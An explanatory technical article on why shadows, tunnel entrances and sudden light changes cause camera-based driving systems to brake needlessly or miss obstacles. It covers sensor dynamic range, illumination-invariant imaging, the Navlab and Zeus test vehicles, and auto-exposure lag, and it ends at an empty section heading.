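# How shadows, tunnels and sudden changes of light mislead camera-based driving systems

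## How cameras see a road, and why shadows and tunnels mislead them

Camera-based driving systems warn, steer or brake using images, most often from a camera behind the windscreen. Light can mislead a system into braking for an obstacle that isn't there, such as when it mistakes a shadow for one, or into missing a real obstacle, such as a car stopped in the dark just inside a tunnel. On a sunny afternoon, for example, an overpass can cast a dark band with sharp edges across the road. A human driver hardly notices it, but in the camera's image it is a dark block in the lane ahead that grows as the car approaches, much as the back of a stopped lorry would.

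Something like this may have happened in Bourne, Massachusetts, on 4 January 2025. A 2021 Tesla Model 3 was crossing a bridge on cruise control, with the sun low behind it, when it braked by itself and lost about 10 mph in less than a second. In a complaint to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, the driver blamed the shadows of the bridge's girders. The complaint, reproduced on vindecoder.site as *NHTSA ODI #11635926* (2025), gives the driver's explanation but does not establish the cause.

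Carmakers treat light as a known weakness. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist* lists shadows that trees, guardrails or noise barriers cast on lane markings, and another edition of the page adds sudden changes of brightness at a tunnel's entrance or exit. Such lists are evidence that the engineers consider a failure possible, but they don't show how often it happens or why. The explanation starts with what a pixel measures.

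### One number, two causes

Each pixel measures the light that arrives from one small patch of the scene. Barrow and Tenenbaum (1978), in *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images*, wrote that light as a product:

L = I × R × cos i

Here I is the illumination, the light falling on the surface, and R is the reflectance, the fraction of that light the surface reflects. The angle i is the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface. The formula holds for an ideally matt surface under a single point of light, which describes dry asphalt fairly well but wet asphalt poorly. On a flat road the sun strikes every patch at the same angle, so the cosine can be included in the illumination, and the camera records only the product of illumination and reflectance.

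Some illustrative numbers show how much trouble this causes. Let asphalt reflect 0.1 of the light and white paint 0.5. Let full sun put 100,000 lux on the road (lux is the unit for light falling on a surface) and let the shade of the overpass leave 10,000. The pixel values, in relative units, are then:

| Surface | In sun | In shade |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (reflectance 0.1) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| White paint (reflectance 0.5) | 50,000 | 5,000 |

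White paint in the shade is half as bright as bare asphalt in the sun. A simple program might look for lane markings by counting anything brighter than a fixed threshold as paint. With the threshold at 20,000, it finds the line in the sun but loses it where the shadow begins. With the threshold at 3,000, it finds the line in the shade but also counts the entire sunlit road as paint. No single threshold works in both places, because it would have to be below 5,000 to detect the shaded paint and above 10,000 to exclude the sunlit asphalt.

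An edge finder, a program that looks for abrupt steps in brightness, does no better. The shadow's edge has a contrast of 10 to 1 and the painted line's edge only 5 to 1, so any contrast threshold low enough to detect the line also detects the shadow. If the program measures differences instead of ratios, the line in the sun stands out, with a step of 40,000. But the line in the shade has a step of only 4,000, so a threshold low enough to detect it also detects the shadow's edge on bare asphalt, a step of 9,000. The largest step in the picture, 45,000, is within the painted line, where the light changes from sun to shade but the surface stays the same.

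Different surfaces can also produce the same pixel value. A pixel of 5,000 could be white paint in the shade of the overpass, asphalt in a lighter shadow that lets half the sunlight through, or a strip of fresh tar, reflectance 0.05, in full sun. Barrow and Tenenbaum noted that a black sheet of paper in bright sunlight may reflect more light than a white sheet in shadow, yet people still see the black sheet as black and the white sheet as white. They objected that the vision programs of their day had no basis for deciding which steps in brightness marked the boundary of an object and which were only shadows.

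People manage this mostly by looking at more than one patch. Adelson and Pentland drew a figure with two edges that have exactly the same step in brightness, but because of the surroundings, viewers see one as a change of surface colour and the other as a change of light on a folded surface. In the overpass example, the painted line helps because it continues through the shadow and is five times as bright as the asphalt beside it on both sides of the shadow's edge. Shade divides both brightness values by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

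A program that interprets camera images has to make assumptions about the world, and shadows violate the most natural one. An influential early method, which grew out of Edwin Land's retinex theory of 1971, assumed that sharp edges come from surfaces and gradual changes come from the light. This works on an evenly lit wall, but at midday an overpass casts a shadow with a sharp edge on the road. That edge comes entirely from the light, yet the method classifies it as paint.

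Researchers are still working on how to separate a surface's reflectance from its shading. *Invariant Descriptors for Intrinsic Reflectance Optimization* (2022) describes the task as ill-posed, because one pixel value has to yield two unknowns. *Texture-aware Intrinsic Image Decomposition with Model- and Learning-based Priors* (2025) treats texture as the hard case, because a pattern of dots may be print on a flat surface or the shading of real bumps. Any dark patch on a road is similarly ambiguous, since it may be dark material or a shadow.

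### When the light exceeds what the camera can record

So far the camera has recorded everything correctly, and the errors have come from how the system interprets the image. A tunnel adds a different problem, because the camera may not record part of the scene.

The dynamic range of a camera is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light it can record in one image. Engineers give it in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 60 dB means a thousand to one and 120 dB a million to one. The overpass scene runs from 1,000 to 50,000, a ratio of 50, or 34 dB, which any modern sensor can record. The ratio is far larger at a tunnel mouth. If the inside of the tunnel receives 50 lux and the road outside 100,000, the light differs by a factor of 2,000. Surfaces that reflect between 5% and 80% of that light add a factor of 16, which brings the ratio to 32,000 to one, or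 90 dB. With headlamps and the glint of sun on metal included, the range at the entrance or exit of a tunnel can reach 180 dB, a billion to one.

A pixel saturates when it receives more light than it can record, and everything above that level comes out as the same white. *Saturation* destroys detail permanently. If a white car and the background behind it both saturate, the data contain no difference between them for later processing to find. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes examples from public driving datasets in which direct sun erases the detail of the road surface. In the dark parts of an image, noise hides detail. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, a simulation of cameras in driving scenes, estimate that a typical small pixel catches a few dozen photons per exposure at night. Photons arrive at random, so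 a count of 36 varies by about 6 either way, which is enough to hide a dark coat against a dark wall.

Sensor makers widen the dynamic range by recording the scene more than once. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reported 97 dB from a single exposure and 120 dB when it was combined with a second exposure 126 times shorter. Another design puts two light detectors of different sizes into each pixel. Liu and colleagues simulated such a sensor in a tunnel. The large detector, read at low gain, saturated across the tunnel's opening. Combining it with the small detector, which is 100 times less sensitive, kept the contrast of the whole scene.

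This was a simulation of a still scene, and a better sensor does not reduce flare. Flare is light that dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture scatter inside the lens, so a bright source spreads over nearby parts of the image before the light reaches the sensor. Liu and colleagues photographed one night scene and simulated another, both with exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The cyclist in the photographs and the motorcyclist in the simulation at first became easier to see as the exposure grew longer. At the longest exposure, flare from the headlamps behind each rider covered a good part of him.

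A camera's auto-exposure uses the brightness of earlier images to set the exposure time (how long the sensor collects light) and the gain (the amplification of the signal) for the next one. *Neural Auto Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) describes a popular rule based on the average brightness of the image. At a tunnel mouth, that average comes mostly from the scene the car is about to leave.

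### From the image to the brake

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trace the path of an image through an automated vehicle. A lens focuses light onto a grid of photosensitive elements, which cannot distinguish colours and so sit behind a mosaic of colour filters. The sensor converts the charges into numbers, often line by line. An image signal processor then reconstructs full colour at every pixel, adjusts tone, suppresses noise and usually reduces the number of brightness levels. An image with 8 bits per channel has only 256 levels per channel to represent the sensor's 120 dB dynamic range, so a faint contrast that the sensor recorded can disappear before object detection begins.

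The finished image goes to the detector, today usually a neural network, which draws boxes around what it finds and gives each box a label and a score. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next and estimates distance and speed. A final program decides whether to warn or brake.

The detector can draw a box labelled "vehicle" around the overpass's shadow on the road. Every later step may then work perfectly and still treat the shadow as an obstacle. One common way to get distance from a single camera assumes a flat road and multiplies the camera's height by its focal length in pixels, then divides by how many pixels below the horizon the object meets the road. With a camera 1.4 m up and a focal length of 1,400 pixels, a shadow whose near edge is 49 pixels below the horizon is correctly measured as 40 m away. A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) would reach it in 1.6 seconds. Braking hard, at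 8 m/s², the car needs 39 m to stop, so the system would have to brake now if the obstacle were real.

A tracker can remove flickering false detections by requiring an object to appear in several consecutive images. Five images at 30 per second take a sixth of a second, during which the car travels about 4 m. This check does not remove the overpass's shadow, which stays in place and grows steadily in the images, as a stopped vehicle would. But because the shadow lies flat, its far edge moves through the images like a line on the road rather than the top of a tailgate. A system must measure this geometry to tell the two apart.

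Real objects can be lost at every stage. Saturation or noise can hide them at the sensor, compression can remove them in the image processor, the detector can score them too low, and the tracker can discard them after a gap of a few images. Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Autonomous Driving*, list the spread of errors from one module to the next among the main disadvantages of systems built from separate modules. Their example is a fatal Tesla crash in which, on their account, the perception software classified a white trailer as sky and every later module relied on that error. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network to turn images directly into steering and pedal commands. It has no separate list of objects through which to pass on a mistake, but Yurtsever and colleagues note that such systems are hard to interpret. Without a list to inspect, it is also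 harder to find out afterwards whether a shadow caused an error.

### Why a trained detector can fail where a person would not

A modern detector learns from labelled images rather than using a brightness threshold like the one in the example above. People mark the vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines in many images, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its output matches the marks. The network can use the whole area around a pixel, which contains the information about shadows, so it handles most of them.

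However, the procedure rewards any cue that predicts the marks, whether the cue belongs to the object or only tends to accompany it. By day nearly every car has a dark strip on the road beneath it. A network might come to treat a dark strip with a sharp near edge as good evidence for a car, and in ordinary traffic it would be right. Under the overpass, though, there is a strip but no car. A car in the mouth of a tunnel may have no strip beneath it, because there is no sun to cast one. Ceccarelli and Secci (2022), in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, warn in general terms that trained systems may rely on biased data and reach unsafe decisions. Training does not rule out reliance on the dark strip, but only experiment can show whether a given network relies on it. More images of overpasses would help, but unusual combinations of light and place are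 scarce in any collection.

Ceccarelli and Secci also list altered brightness, up to an entirely black or white image, as a type of camera failure, and they attribute it to a broken shutter, diaphragm or iris. At a tunnel mouth, a working camera can briefly produce a nearly black or white image, and a self-test that looks for broken parts would find no fault.

### False alarms, misses and the threshold between them

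A detector gives a false alarm when it reports something that is not there, and a miss occurs when it fails to report something that is. Since the detector gives each possible detection a score, developers must choose a threshold above which the car acts. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Suppose the detector scores the overpass shadow at 0.55 and a grey van in a dark tunnel mouth at 0.50. With the threshold at 0.6, the car ignores both, which is right for the shadow but could cause a fatal crash with the van. With the threshold at 0.45, it brakes for both. No threshold makes the car brake for the van but not for the shadow, because the shadow scores higher. Fixing this requires more accurate scores, which take better images, a better detector or another sensor.

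A car that errs on the side of braking will often brake for nothing, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a system decides once a second whether to brake, and a million seconds of driving (about 280 hours) contain one real emergency. Even if it wrongly decides to brake only once in 100,000 decisions, it will brake about ten times for nothing and once for the emergency. Each false alarm is a hazard to whoever is following, and a driver who experiences a few may switch the function off.

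Manufacturers ease this trade-off by having the system respond in steps. Honda's *Collision Mitigation Braking System™ (CMBS™)* describes three: an alert, then an alert with light braking, then forceful braking once the system determines that a collision is unavoidable. A false alarm at the first step produces only a beep. Honda adds that the system may go straight to the last step. A shadow that crosses the threshold late, at short range, could plausibly cause this. According to Ford's *Collision warning with brake support*, drivers who find the warnings too frequent can lower the sensitivity, which makes warnings fewer and later. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* tells Model Y owners that the cruise control may slow the car for vehicles or objects that do not exist.

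### Radar, lidar and the person at the wheel

Two other sensors, radar and lidar, supply their own illumination, so they do not depend on sunlight. Radar sends out radio waves, times the echo to get an object's distance, and uses the shift in the echo's frequency to get the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. A shadow on asphalt returns no echo of its own. However, radar measures direction only coarsely, and an ordinary automotive unit may have difficulty telling a bridge above the road from a vehicle on it. Lidar times laser pulses instead and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which a flat road stays flat whatever shadows fall across it. Barrow and Tenenbaum long ago showed laser rangefinder images that were entirely free of shadows. Lidar costs more than a camera, works less well in fog and heavy rain, and cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

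Adding a second sensor does not necessarily remove the first one's weaknesses. Honda sells its emergency braking both with a camera alone and with a camera and radar. *CMBS™ Limitations* for the radar version still lists tunnel entrances and exits, low sun, and the shadows of trees and buildings. Honda warns that both versions may brake needlessly under low structures at high speed, so radar alone cannot explain that fault. Much depends on how the software combines the two sensors' data when they disagree.

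The consequences of an error also depend on who is driving. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with speed, steering or both, and the driver must always watch the road. At level 3, the driver may attend to other things but must take over quickly on request. Yurtsever and colleagues cite studies in which the takeover itself raised the risk of a collision. At level 4, the car needs no human attention within a limited area, which is how driverless taxis operate. At level 5, it would need none anywhere. Emergency braking doesn't fit neatly into these levels because it intervenes only briefly while a person drives.

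Nearly all the cars on sale with these functions offer only driver assistance. Honda states that its package is not an autonomous driving system. The driver therefore has to act whenever the system misses something, and can also cut a false alarm short. In Bourne, the driver pressed the accelerator and the braking stopped. But by then the car has already begun to slow, and the vehicle behind has had to react. A driverless car has nobody to press the pedal, so the system has to identify the dark band as a shadow without a driver's help.

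## Finding the road under tree shadows: Navlab and illumination-invariant images

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh fitted a van with computers and cameras and tried to make it follow paths using camera images. They called it the Navlab, short for Navigation Laboratory. One test route was a narrow asphalt path through a park, with no lane markings. On sunny days, the trees beside it cast patchy shadows over both the asphalt and the grass. Such shadows mislead programs that follow edges, so the Navlab group had its programs sort pixels by colour instead.

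Colour is a better guide than brightness, but shade changes colour too. A sunlit patch receives direct sunlight as well as the blue light of the sky. A shaded patch receives only the skylight, so it looks bluer as well as darker. The illustrative pixel values below assume that the shade leaves a tenth of the green light:

| Surface | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt in sun | 1,100 | 1,000 | 900 |
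| Asphalt in shade | 83 | 100 | 125 |
| Grass in sun | 500 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Grass in shade | 38 | 100 | 42 |

A program that averages sunlit and shaded asphalt into a single road colour would get values of roughly 592, 550 and 513. With the three values treated as coordinates, sunlit grass lies 506 units from that average and shaded asphalt lies 782 units from it. If the program accepted colours close to the average as road, it would accept sunlit grass before shaded asphalt.

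### SCARF: several colours for one road

*SCARF* (Supervised Classification Applied to Road Following; Crisman and Thorpe, 1993) avoided this average by using a set of colour classes, some for the road and some for everything else, so that sunlit and shaded asphalt could each have their own. Each class was a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean colour and a spread around it.

For every new image, the computer first reduced the number of pixels, which saved time and averaged out some of the noise. It then used Bayes' rule to work out how likely each pixel was to show road. For a pixel of colour x:

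P(road | x) = [sum of P(c) × p(x | c) over the road classes] ÷ [the same sum over all classes]

Here P(c) is the share of the image that class c usually covers, and p(x | c) is the probability density of colour x within that class. Suppose shaded road covers 20% of the image and shaded grass covers 30%, and the density of a certain dark blue-grey is 0.020 for the road and 0.002 for the grass. If the other classes almost never have that colour, the probability that the pixel is road is 0.0040 / 0.0046, or 87%. The pixel can now be recognised as road even though it is ten times darker than sunlit asphalt.

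Because some pixels were still misclassified, SCARF compared candidate roads and intersections with the whole image. For each candidate, it generated the probability image that a perfect classifier would produce, then chose the candidate whose probability image best matched the actual one. A misjudged patch of shade in the middle of the road therefore mattered little, because the pixels around it outweighed it. SCARF then passed the chosen candidate to the program that planned the vehicle's path.

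An earlier version, described in *Color Vision for Road Following* (Crisman and Thorpe, 1989), combined two cameras to give each pixel six colour values. With one lens set for the sun and the other for the shade, the pair could cover a wider dynamic range than either camera alone. Once SCARF had chosen a road, it updated its colour classes, using the pixels inside the road as new examples of road colours and those outside as new examples of everything else. "Supervised" in the name refers to these labels, which came from the system's own previous result.

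*Application-driven approaches*, an overview of colour methods in machine vision, describes SCARF more simply, as using a single Gaussian around an average road colour. A single Gaussian wide enough to cover both sunlit and shaded road also covers the colours in between, some of which may belong to grass or soil.

SCARF's weakness was that it interpreted each image using colour classes learned from the previous one. Crisman and Thorpe (1990), in a book version of the same paper, described SCARF as designed for sunshine and shadow under constant illumination. When a cloud covers the sun, every colour on the path changes at once, and the classes learned a moment earlier no longer match the scene. This loop can also reinforce a mistake. If the program places the road a metre too far to the left, it learns the colour of the grass there as a road colour, which makes it more likely to repeat the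 error in the next image.

Crisman and Thorpe (1991) described a slower companion system for changeable light in *UNSCARF, A Color Vision System for the Detection of Unstructured Roads*. It grouped pixels of similar colour and position without any labels, then looked for the combination of groups that best matched the shape of a road. Because UNSCARF started afresh with each image, it needed no prediction of where the road was, and it could find the road for a system that had lost it. However, it relied more heavily on shape, and a hard-edged band of shade across the path could mislead it because the shade also forms a group of similar pixels.

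### Computing a value that shade does not change

Both Navlab systems find the road in images where shade has changed its colour. In *On the Removal of Shadows From Images*, Finlayson, Hordley and colleagues (2006) instead computed a single grey value for each pixel that depends on the surface and hardly at all on the light. In *Illumination Invariant Imaging*, Maddern, Stewart and colleagues (2014) used a simple form of this method on a car.

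The method assumes that the surface is matt, that pixel values rise in proportion to the light, and that each colour channel responds to a single wavelength (λB for blue, λG for green and λR for red). It also assumes that the light has the spectrum of a heated black body, an ideal object that glows red, then white, then bluish as its temperature rises. Daylight is close to this, and engineers describe its colour by the temperature T of the matching black body. Maddern and colleagues cite a range from 4,000 kelvins at deep sunset to 25,000 for blue sky.

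Taking logarithms turns the product of illumination and reflectance into a sum, so for each of the three channels:

ln(pixel value) = brightness term + surface term − k / (T × λ)

The brightness term covers the strength and angle of the light and is the same in all three channels. The surface term depends on the surface and the camera. The last term contains the colour of the light, and k is a physical constant, about 0.0144 metre-kelvins. Now take the green equation, subtract α times the blue one and subtract (1 − α) times the red one:

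V = ln G − α ln B − (1 − α) ln R

The brightness term drops out, because 1 − α − (1 − α) = 0. The light's colour drops out too, whatever the temperature, if α satisfies

1/λG = α/λB + (1 − α)/λR

so that α = (1/λG − 1/λR) / (1/λB − 1/λR). One of the cameras on Maddern and colleagues' car had its peaks at 470, 540 and 620 nanometres. The reciprocals are 0.002128, 0.001852 and 0.001613, so α = 0.000239 / 0.000515, or about 0.464. Two other cameras with slightly different peaks came out at 0.398 and 0.471.

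The pixel values in the table above come from this model, with sunlight at 5,500 kelvins and skylight at 10,000. Asphalt has V = −0.002 in the sun and −0.004 in the shade, a small difference caused by rounding the pixel values. Grass has 0.930 in the sun and 0.921 in the shade. The shadow almost disappears in V, while grass and asphalt remain far apart.

Dividing out the brightness alone would not remove the shadow, because the ratio of red to blue on the asphalt also falls, from 1.22 in the sun to 0.66 in the shade. Finlayson and colleagues show a photograph in which the shadow remains visible after such a division. To find the invariant value, they plot ln(R/G) against ln(B/G) for each pixel. As the light changes from yellowish to bluish, the points for each surface move along a straight line, and the lines for different surfaces are parallel. A pixel's position across these lines therefore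 depends on the surface but not on the light. Measuring that position is the same calculation as V, which can also be written as −α ln(B/G) − (1 − α) ln(R/G).

White paint is hard to tell from asphalt in the invariant image. If the paint reflects all three colours equally, say 5,000 in each channel, its V is exactly 0, while the asphalt's is −0.002. The method removes differences in brightness, and brightness is most of what separates a lane marking from the road. Finlayson and colleagues ran into this problem when they reconstructed full-colour images without shadows. They treated any edge that appeared in the original but not in the invariant image as a shadow's edge and erased it. In one of their examples, this also erased part of the edge of a white road line. They expected trouble with complex shadows and with soft, poorly defined ones too, and leaves cast both.

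### Tests on real roads

In *Road Detection Based on Illuminant Invariance*, Álvarez and López (2011) used only the grey image, because reconstructing the colours takes much longer. Their program assumes that the bottom of the image, about 4 metres ahead of the camera, shows road. It counts how often each invariant value occurs in nine small squares there, then classifies other pixels as road if their values are common in those squares and they connect to them. It builds a new model for each image, so errors don't carry over from one image to the next as they do in SCARF. But if another car fills the bottom of the image, the program will base its model on the car's colour instead of the road's.

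Each camera also needs its own direction across the parallel lines. Álvarez and López found it automatically by trying every angle from 0° to 179° and keeping the one that grouped the invariant values most tightly, averaged over 15 images. Their estimates stayed between 43° and 45°, while those from the older single-image procedure ranged from 40° to 65°. A laboratory colour chart gave 42.3°.

Álvarez and López tested the program on 700 hand-marked images, 250 of a road just after rain and 450 from a sunny day with heavy shadows and traffic. In each of 20 rounds, they used 35 images to set the acceptance threshold and the other 665 to test it. The score combined precision (how much of the area marked as road was road) with recall (how much of the road the program found). The invariant image beat a common alternative that describes colour by hue, saturation and intensity, both in strong shadow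 and with other vehicles present. This is good evidence for the choice of colour measure, but weaker evidence that the program would work on other roads, because the images for setting the threshold and for testing it came from the same drives with the same camera. The unoptimised program took 0.6 seconds per image, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 15 metres, though they expected to reduce this to less than 0.05 seconds.

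Maddern and colleagues tested whether a place looks the same at different hours. They drove a modified Nissan Leaf around a 670-metre loop once an hour for 24 hours and compared the images from 71 spots. Between 07:00 and 20:00, the invariant images of a spot resembled one another clearly more than the ordinary colour images did. At night the ordinary images were more consistent. They also searched for the α that made the daytime images most alike and found about 0.49, near the 0.464 from the data sheet. In the example above, an error equal to the difference between those values would leave a trace of the shadow of about 0.016, which is very small compared with the gap of 0.93 between asphalt and grass. An earlier system, which Corke, Paul and colleagues (2013) described in *Dealing with Shadows*, needed hand-marked pictures of materials in shadow to calibrate the camera.

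The car used these images mainly to work out where it was. With a single camera and a three-dimensional survey of the route, it found its position by day to within 0.4 metres and 1.8 degrees. Invariant images were therefore good enough for the job, but a separate comparison with two cameras gives a better measure of how much they contributed. The existing program, which matched ordinary grey images against those from earlier drives, had a 40% chance of going 100 metres without recognising where it was. Running a second matcher on invariant images alongside it cut that chance to 5%. *Shady Dealings* (McManus, Churchill and colleagues, 2014) describes this parallel design, which keeps the ordinary images because the invariant ones are noisier and sometimes give fewer matches, as they did near a car park.

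Maddern and colleagues also report a test in which a program labelled the parts of street scenes. Invariant images improved the results for every type of object except vehicles and pavements. They attribute the lack of improvement for vehicles to reflections, since shiny bodywork breaks the assumption that surfaces are matt, and pavements look too much like the road beside them. The exception for vehicles matters because a car has to recognise them to decide whether to brake.

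### Where the assumptions break

The formula returns a value even when the three numbers put into it are useless. If strong sun saturates all three channels, each records its maximum and V is 0 whatever the surface. In the example above, the value for asphalt is almost exactly 0, so overexposed grass would count as road.

Dark pixels cause a different problem, because a small error in their value can change V a lot. On the 256-level scale of an ordinary image, sunlit asphalt might have a green value of 100 and shaded asphalt 10. An error of one level changes V by about 0.01 in the sun and about 0.1 in the shade. If the green value is only 2, as it may be just inside a tunnel, losing one level changes V by 0.69, which is most of the difference between asphalt and grass. Maddern and colleagues saw the worst daytime faults at the boundaries between bright sun and deep shadow, where a single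 exposure rarely suits both sides. They recommend ignoring any pixel with a channel outside the camera's reliable range. This is sensible, but at a tunnel mouth it could leave a hole in the part of the image the car needs. Álvarez and López, whose method missed road in the same kinds of area, thought a camera with a higher dynamic range would help.

Image processing can make the method fail even when the exposure is right. Finlayson and colleagues took one of their main examples with a camera modified to give unprocessed output. A tone curve that raises every value to the same power does no harm, because it only rescales V. But a processor also mixes the colour channels and clips bright values, and both steps break the equations. JPEG compression can do further damage because it usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, and the invariant image contains only colour information.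 Finlayson and colleagues did get good results from several ordinary cameras, so these faults do not always ruin the image, but a developer would have to check each camera and its settings.

Artificial light is the most serious limit for tunnels. The orange sodium lamps of older tunnels and streets emit most of their light in a narrow band and almost none in the blue, so no black body matches them. Relative to red, an illustrative lamp might give 60% as much green as sunlight does and only 5% as much blue. This would shift V by ln 0.6 − 0.464 × ln 0.05, or +0.88, so asphalt would come out at 0.88, close to the 0.93 of sunlit grass. White LEDs don't match a black body either, and Maddern and colleagues found that the invariant images were poor under sodium streetlights and LED headlamps on their night drives.

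They suggested using ordinary images at night, which works because streetlamps stay in place and give much the same light at every hour. A car could also use ordinary images deep inside a tunnel. But near the entrance, daylight and lamplight mix in proportions that change with every metre, so neither ordinary nor illumination-invariant images stay consistent.

### Learned removal, and what shadows are good for

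A neural network can learn some of what the formula leaves out. *PCA based Computation of Illumination-Invariant Space for Road Detection* used both. For each image, it took the direction along which the values varied least as the invariant direction, then gave the resulting images to neural networks that detect roads. This made the networks more accurate, which suggests they had not fully learned to discount shadows on their own.

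Newer shadow removers don't need the formula or a value for α. Their developers train a network on pairs of photographs, one with a shadow and one without, to turn the first into the second. The network can learn to handle lamps and compressed files if the pairs include them. Developers can easily make pairs in a studio by blocking a lamp, but on a road the traffic moves on before the shadow does. NTIRE's 2025 shadow-removal contest judged entries on how closely they matched the shadow-free photograph and how people rated the result. Neither measure tests whether a car would find the road. A network that has learned to replace dark patches with plausible asphalt could, in principle, erase a dark van in a tunnel mouth and still produce an excellent-looking picture.

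Removing shadows also discards information. A detector can no longer use the dark strip under a car as a cue, and a shadow can also reveal something the camera cannot see directly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a system called ShadowCam that uses shadows to detect movement behind corners. It lines up successive images of a patch of ground near a corner and amplifies small changes in brightness, which an illumination-invariant image would erase. If the changes are large enough, it reports that something is moving behind the corner. In an indoor car park, it detected an approaching car about 0.7 seconds before a lidar, which can detect the car only once it is in view. The researchers had tuned it to the lighting of that car park, and outdoors a passing cloud or a swaying branch also changes the brightness of the ground.

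## Entering and leaving a tunnel: exposure control on test vehicles

In June 2019, student teams competed with self-driving cars at Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan, in the second year of the SAE AutoDrive Challenge. The University of Toronto won with Zeus, a Chevrolet Bolt carrying four cameras and a lidar. One course led through a tunnel 10 metres long, with traffic lights beyond the exit. Zeus correctly classified the lights as green on the approach, but inside the tunnel it classified them as red and slowed down. Burnett, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Zeus*, attribute the error to the camera's auto-exposure, which adapted to the dark tunnel and over-exposed the scene outside.

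The over-exposure probably removed the lamps' colour. Suppose a well-exposed green lamp has pixel values of 60 for red, 200 for green and 120 for blue, out of a maximum of 255. With eight times the exposure, all three values would reach that maximum, and the lamp would appear white. The team had trained the detector only on red and green lights, so it had no label for a lamp of unclear colour, and it labelled unlit lamps almost at random.

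Zeus had a map with the position of every traffic light, and its software treated each light as red until the detector identified it as green. If an intersection had several lights, all of them had to be green. Zeus would therefore also have slowed if the detector had lost the lights altogether. This default is sensible because mistaking red for green could cause a crash, but it means a brief loss of image quality can make the car brake.

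The team published one image from before the tunnel and one from inside it, and the second shows the washed-out scene and the wrong label. The images make the explanation convincing, although the team did not report repeating the run with a fixed exposure. The detector was also unstable outside the tunnel. At another intersection, it misclassified the lights when the car's pitching slightly changed the image.

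Burnett and colleagues suggest cameras with a wider dynamic range, several cameras with different exposures, or map data that let the car plan exposure changes before it reaches a tunnel. Zeus already had two forward-facing cameras, one with a wide lens and one with a narrow lens, so the team could have tried different exposures without new hardware.

### Why the exposure lags

After each image, an auto-exposure program compares the brightness with a target, corrects the exposure time and the gain, and waits for the next image. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, a method for designing cameras and their exposure control together, use a simple version as a baseline. It aims for an average pixel value of half the maximum, which in an 8-bit image is 255:

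correction = 0.5 × 255 / average pixel value

A pixel's value is proportional to the exposure time, the gain and the incoming light. The program multiplies both the exposure time and the gain by the square root of the correction, so their product changes by the full correction. If the average is 32, the correction is about 4, and the program doubles both settings.

This rule recovers from darkness much faster than from over-exposure. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues, 2026) gives light levels of 30 lux inside a tunnel and 80,000 lux outside, a ratio of about 2,700 to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole view changes at once when the car leaves the tunnel. The first image outside is completely white. Its average would be around 340,000 if pixel values had no limit, but they cannot exceed 255, so the rule only halves the exposure. After ten such corrections the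 image is still white. The eleventh brings back detail and the twelfth reaches the target.

At 30 images per second, twelve corrections take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 metres. If the adjustment takes half a second, the car travels about 14 metres, which is longer than the tunnel at Mcity.

The first image at the entrance is almost black. If the program treats any average below 1 as 1, it multiplies the exposure by 127 in the first correction and reaches the target in the second. The rule can make a large correction when an image is too dark, but a saturated image does not show how large the correction needs to be.

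Real controllers differ from this rule. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026), a paper on measuring a driver's pulse by camera, describes controllers that respond sooner by counting very bright and very dark pixels, but notes that feedback can lag behind abrupt changes. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), on in-car heart-rate cameras, reports that one common kind of feedback controller converges slowly and oscillates, so it cannot keep up with the changing light in a fast-moving car.

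A faster exposure-control loop would not solve the problem on the approach. A tunnel mouth 8 metres wide and 5 metres high, 50 metres ahead of a camera with a focal length of 1,400 pixels, covers 224 by 140 pixels, or 1.5% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. This is too small to change the image's average brightness much, so the exposure stays right for the sunlit road and a car stopped inside the mouth stays black. At 100 km/h, the approaching car needs about 48 metres to stop, even with hard braking.

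The part of the image that the program measures therefore matters. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) found in simulation that giving more weight to the centre of the image reduced the risk of a badly chosen exposure. On a straight road, the centre usually contains the tunnel mouth or the exit, so the exposure starts to change earlier. However, this weighting gives a poorer exposure at the sides, where a pedestrian or a merging car may be.

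### Longer exposure or more gain

Inside the tunnel, a longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. If a person stands 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side of a car travelling at 100 km/h, the person's image moves sideways at about 1,170 pixels per second, with the same focal length of 1,400 pixels. A 5-millisecond exposure blurs the image by 6 pixels, and a 30-millisecond exposure blurs it by 35, which is half the width of a person at that distance.

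Higher gain avoids the blur but amplifies noise. Yan and colleagues model the variance of a pixel's noise as

σ² = g σp² I + g² σr²

where g is the gain relative to a reference setting, I is the pixel's value, and σp and σr describe the random arrival of photons and the sensor's own noise. If the camera quarters the exposure time and quadruples the gain, the pixel's value stays the same, but the photon noise doubles and the sensor's own noise quadruples.

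In simulations with extra noise, an exposure network trained without blur set longer exposures and lower gain. The resulting blur made objects harder to detect, especially with a small-pixel camera that already needed long exposures. When a car enters a tunnel, its camera images may therefore reach the target brightness within a few frames but still be blurred. At the exit there is plenty of light, so the images are clear once they stop coming out white.

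### Choosing the settings in advance

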